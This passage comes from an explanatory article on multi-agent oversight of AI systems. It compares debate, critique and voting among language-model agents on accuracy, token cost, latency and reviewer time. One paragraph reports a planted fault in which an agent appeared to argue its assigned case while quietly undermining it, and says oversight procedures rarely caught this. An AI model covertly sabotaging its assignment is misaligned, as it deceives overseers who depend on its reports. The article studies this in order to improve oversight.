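| GPT-OSS 20B | 40.2% | 66.7% | 53.9% | 50.0% |

Private reviews followed by a vote worked best for all three models. Reading the other reviews hurt results the most, because of a harmless oddity in the data. One feed contained financial results from after the simulated date, and most agents mentioned this in their reports. An agent voting alone usually named the real culprit. After reading that its colleagues had all noticed the odd data, it added the analyst who used that feed to its vote. The real culprit stayed on most ballots, but the innocent analyst received at least as many votes.

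This kind of conformity is less visible than switching sides, because each agent kept its own suspect and added the group's. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that the shared reports led the agents to identify what looked unusual instead of what had caused the failure.

The effect depended on the task. In a simulated rehabilitation clinic, sharing the reviews made little difference, but questioning lowered accuracy by 13 to 16 points. On 121 failures from other multi-agent systems, which had short records and at most four agents, none of the steps had a clear effect.

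The comparison with the single evaluator favors the agents. Their combined verdict always lists exactly as many components as were at fault, a number an overseer wouldn't know, while the single evaluator can name too many or none. The evaluator also had only one attempt. Neither advantage affects the comparison between private and shared reviews, so that result is more reliable.

In one planted fault especially relevant to oversight, an agent assigned to argue for an investment appeared to do so while quietly undermining the case. The full procedure identified this fault in only 3 of 51 runs, and the single evaluator almost never did. The agents were much better at noticing when another agent made a false report than when it worked against its own assignment.

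### What separate agents add to one model's internal conversation

Even a single reasoning model produces something like a discussion, as Kim and Lai's team found with DeepSeek-R1. They also found that models rewarded only for correct answers began to write more conversationally. This suggests that the internal exchange helps the model solve problems and isn't written only for a reader. It may therefore be more informative than a debate, where debaters write to win.

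Splitting the conversation among separate agents gives the overseer more control. Each agent can influence the others only through messages, so the overseer knows what each one had read and can remove a message and run the next step again. Dellibarda Varela's team did this by rerunning only the vote with different information. An overseer can also edit a single model's reasoning, but the proposal, objection and decision form one continuous text, which makes it harder to isolate what each depended on.

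Splitting reasoning among agents can also weaken a good objection. In Batra's experiment, the same text had more influence on a model when it carried that model's own label, so a model may take a doubt more seriously when the doubt appears to be its own. This is only a hint, because the experiment changed labels on earlier responses, not on thoughts within a chain of reasoning. Splitting also doesn't remove hidden reasoning, since three agents that reason before they speak have three hidden chains of reasoning instead of one.

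The benefit therefore depends on what the overseer keeps separate. For the coffee report, the overseer could collect all three reviews before any reviewer reads the others. If the discussion then changes the verdict, the overseer could delete the message about former drinkers and rerun the last round several times, since a model's answers vary by chance. If the verdict usually changes back, that message caused the change, even if the reviewers gave other reasons. The overseer still has to check the line in the code to find out whether the message was right.

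## What multi-agent oversight costs in computation and human time

Collecting reviews separately, rerunning a round and checking a cited line of code all add work, some of it computation and some of it human attention. The extra computation is small for each answer but adds up over millions of answers. Adding hardware doesn't increase the amount of human attention available.

### Counting the tokens

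Suppose $n$ models each write an answer of $L$ tokens and then revise it $R$ times. In total they write

$$n(R+1)L$$

tokens. Reading grows faster. There are $n$ answers to read before the first revision, $2n$ before the second, and so on. If every model rereads the whole exchange before each revision, the added reading is

$$n \times nL\,(1 + 2 + \dots + R) = \frac{n^2 L\,R(R+1)}{2}.$$

Three models that each write a 500-token answer and revise it twice write 4,500 tokens in total and reread 13,500. The table compares the cost of this debate with that of simpler designs, using invented prices of 10 dollars per million tokens written and 2 dollars per million read. The costs exclude the question and any judge.

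| Design | Tokens written | Tokens reread | Cost | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 500 | 0 | 0.5 cents | 1 |
| Vote among three answers | 1,500 | 0 | 1.5 cents | 1 |
| One answer and one critique | 1,000 | 500 | 1.1 cents | 2 |
| Discussion, three models, two revisions | 4,500 | 13,500 | 7.2 cents | 3 |

Going from three models to six doubles the writing but quadruples the rereading, to 54,000 tokens.

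The exchange may still account for only a small part of the computation. If each model reasons privately for 5,000 tokens before every message, the discussion produces 49,500 tokens instead of 4,500. The coffee report and its code might total 20,000 tokens, so three models reading them three times each would read 180,000.

Debate also adds delay. Three models can answer at the same time, but a critic must wait for an answer to criticise, and each round takes as long as its slowest model. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, timed three models from different companies on exam questions. A vote took 12 seconds on average, and five rounds of debate took 52.5.

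### What the extra computation buys

Motger and colleagues found that debate studies rarely report accuracy together with token use or delay, so some of the published gains may come only from using more computation. Tran and Kiela (2026) tested this in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* by giving every design the same limit on reasoning tokens. The questions required combining several facts, and the table averages the results over four models and two sets of questions.

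| Limit on reasoning tokens | One model | Two debaters | Several answers, a judge picks one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Debate had a clear advantage only at a limit of 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning in any design. With a generous limit, the designs scored nearly the same. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, debate scored 3 points higher on one of the two question sets at the largest limit. But Gemini models working alone tended to stop well short of the limit, so the debaters may have done more reasoning. The limit also excluded the computation used to read messages, and this omission favours debate.

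Tran and Kiela also argue from information theory that an agent's messages can't carry more information about the right answer than the full context they derive from. This is true, but the comparison assumes ideal readers with unlimited computing power. A mathematics problem already implies its answer, yet a critic can still help by doing work that the first model skipped.

Their theory predicts that several agents can beat a single model that uses its context badly. When they replaced 70% of the context with random words, a chain of agents that split the question into steps beat a single model. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single model stayed ahead. A long, cluttered report is closer to the context with irrelevant sentences.

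*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team on tasks in which agents act over many steps. The comparison covered nine models and 260 combinations of model, task and design. The changes in the table are relative, so +81% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | One agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
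| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |

The average change was −0.3%. Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, since one can read company filings while another follows regulatory news, but crafting an object in Minecraft is not. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and finished in three turns, while a team assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check an inventory that all the agents could already see.

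Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The table fits this only loosely, and the statistical term for this effect was no longer significant once they accounted for correlation between results on the same task. How well the work divides seems a better guide to whether to add agents. Separate reviewers could check the coffee report's code, its survey questions and the medical literature, but a single reviewer is probably better suited to tracing one error through a chain of calculations.

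The comparison was also less equal than it looks. The researchers matched reasoning tokens, but teams that discussed the task had about a third as many successes per token as single agents and nearly the same overall success rate, so they must have used almost three times as many tokens in total. When agents worked separately, the researchers joined their outputs without a vote, so the study doesn't test voting among separate agents, one of the alternatives that needs the least computation. Like Tran and Kiela, the researchers measured how well agents do a task, which may differ from how well agents check someone else's work.

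### Spending less on the exchange

Debate uses less computation if each model reads only some of the others. With eight models, each round delivers 56 messages if every model reads all the others, but 16 if each reads only two. *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested this with six copies of GPT-3.5. Having each model read two neighbours instead of all five cut input tokens by 42% to 44% on two mathematics tests, and accuracy was the same or slightly higher. Each test used only 100 questions, so the safest conclusion is that accuracy didn't fall much.

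Later debate systems learn which models' answers each model should read. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, found that having each model read two others picked at random each round worked as well. Across five benchmarks, eight copies of GPT-4o-mini averaged 76.9% with random partners and 76.3% with learned ones. Stopping early saved far more computation than simplifying the choice of partners. Three rounds used 12,400 tokens per question and fourteen used 57,400, but the last eleven rounds didn't improve average accuracy, which was 77.3% after three rounds and 76.9% after fourteen. The main comparison doesn't include a plain vote on the models' first answers, so it doesn't show whether the first exchanges were worth the computation.

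Tokens per agent can also be a misleading measure of efficiency, because the overseer has to run the whole team. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, a 2026 study of web development, found that tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, but total tokens kept rising as the team grew.

Morandi's proposal, from May 2026, is to decide after each round whether to continue:

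1. A judge model scores how closely the answers agree, from 0 to 1.
2. The rule compares how likely that score is in a debate that has reached useful agreement and in one that hasn't, and takes the logarithm of the ratio.
3. It adds the result to a running total.
4. The debate stops when the total reaches 2.94 or −2.94, or after eight rounds.

The limits come from $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$ and keep the rate of each kind of mistake to about 5%, if the scores in different rounds are independent. In one example, a score of 0.85 adds 4.71 and ends the debate immediately.

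The reported saving of about half the rounds comes from simulation. With artificial scores, the rule stopped after an average of 2.4 to 2.6 rounds instead of five. But Morandi chose the score distributions to produce those averages, so the saving is closer to an assumption than a finding. The error rates, the results for easy and hard questions, and the comparison with simpler stopping rules are also simulated. The results with real models are less tidy:

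| Test | Method | Accuracy | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Vote among three | 99.0% | 3 |
| School mathematics | Five rounds | 99.0% | 15 |
| School mathematics | Stopping rule | 97.0% | 4.1 |
| Exam questions | Vote among three | 94.4% | 3 |
| Exam questions | Five rounds | 93.8% | 15 |
| Exam questions | Stopping rule | 94.2% | 32 |

No difference in accuracy within either test was statistically significant, so the vote was the most efficient option on both. On the exam questions, the judge's agreement scores averaged 0.93 when the debate ended on the right answer and 0.95 when it ended on a wrong one. The running total barely changed, and nearly every debate ran to the eight-round limit.

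An overseer can detect this problem in advance by checking whether the scores separate good outcomes from bad ones on questions with known answers. Morandi used 40 questions per test, which is very few for models this accurate, because at 99% accuracy a set of 40 would usually include no failures.

### Costs paid once and costs paid on every use

A developer pays for debate training once, but pays for a discussion or critique with every new answer. If debate adds 500,000 dollars to the cost of training, the extra cost is half a cent per answer if the model gives 100 million answers, and 50 cents per answer if it gives 1 million.

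Kenton and colleagues report that debate needed more training steps than the single-player baseline to reach peak accuracy, partly because it used a lower learning rate. If the two roles share one model, learning one could interfere with learning the other, but separate models would double the memory required. Debate also made the software more complex and the training harder to run, and trial runs in which the critic always wins add to the computation required.

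The critique itself may add little computation. Early in the runs without a critic, the judge's eight verdicts on each answer totaled about 24,000 words. A critique is at most 150 words, not counting the critic's private reasoning.

Models still need checks during use even if training makes them more accurate, because they can be wrong about a particular report.

### Human time

People can read a short debate much faster than the work it is about. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, one of Khan's 900-word debates takes about four minutes and a 5,000-word story takes 21, not counting the time spent weighing the arguments. Khan's judges still did nearly as well as people who could read the whole story.

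For the coffee report, an overseer might need three hours to check the code and text directly. Reading a critique could take four minutes, and checking the line it cites another ten. But relying on the critique saves time only if the overseer leaves the rest unchecked and accepts that anything the critic missed will get through. A critique with nothing specific to check adds reading time without shortening the review. The theorem that a judge needs only a few bits of a debate doesn't show that debate saves human time, because a person has to understand the disputed step before judging it.

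Software companies already face a shortage of reviewers. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that AI-written code at OpenAI and elsewhere quickly outgrows what people can check thoroughly. In a talk of the same name, Trębacz reported that an AI reviewer examines every code change submitted inside OpenAI and that over 80% of developers' reactions were positive. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a summary of that work, OpenAI tuned the reviewer to avoid false alarms even if it missed more bugs, and developers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. Neither figure measures how many bugs it missed. Trębacz also warned in the talk that developers may rely on the reviewer too much, in which case they save time by checking less themselves.

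### When a critique pays for itself

Consider only outputs that a first judge has approved. Let $x$ be the share that are flawed, $d$ the chance that a critique exposes the flaw, and $f$ the chance that it raises a convincing false alarm about a sound output. Let $M$ be what catching an error saves after the cost of fixing it, $F$ the cost of a false alarm, and $c$ the cost of producing and reading one critique. The critique pays for itself when

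$$x\,d\,M > (1-x)\,f\,F + c.$$

Suppose a false alarm wastes 200 dollars of an expert's time and happens on 20% of sound reports. Each critique costs 1 dollar in computation and 10 dollars in reading time. For 1,000 approved reports:

| Flawed reports | Share of flaws the critic exposes | Errors caught | False alarms | Catching an error must save at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 50 | 180 | $940 |
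| 5% | 50% | 25 | 190 | $1,960 |
| 1% | 50% | 5 | 198 | $10,120 |
| 10% | 5% | 5 | 180 | $9,400 |

If a missed error costs the health department 5,000 dollars, the critique is worth buying in the first two cases but not in the last two. Errors are as common in the last case as in the first, but the critic misses most of the errors that the judge misses. An overseer should therefore measure $d$ on flawed work that the judge has approved, since a critic's record on all flawed work includes errors the judge would have caught anyway. The overseer can do the same calculation for a second independent judge to see whether one would be a better purchase.

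Rebuttals made no measurable difference in Elasky's experiment, so it makes sense to estimate the cost of a single critique first. Computation accounts for only $1,000 of the $47,000 spent in the first case. Halving the false alarms would lower the break-even saving from $940 to $580, while free computation would lower it only to $920.
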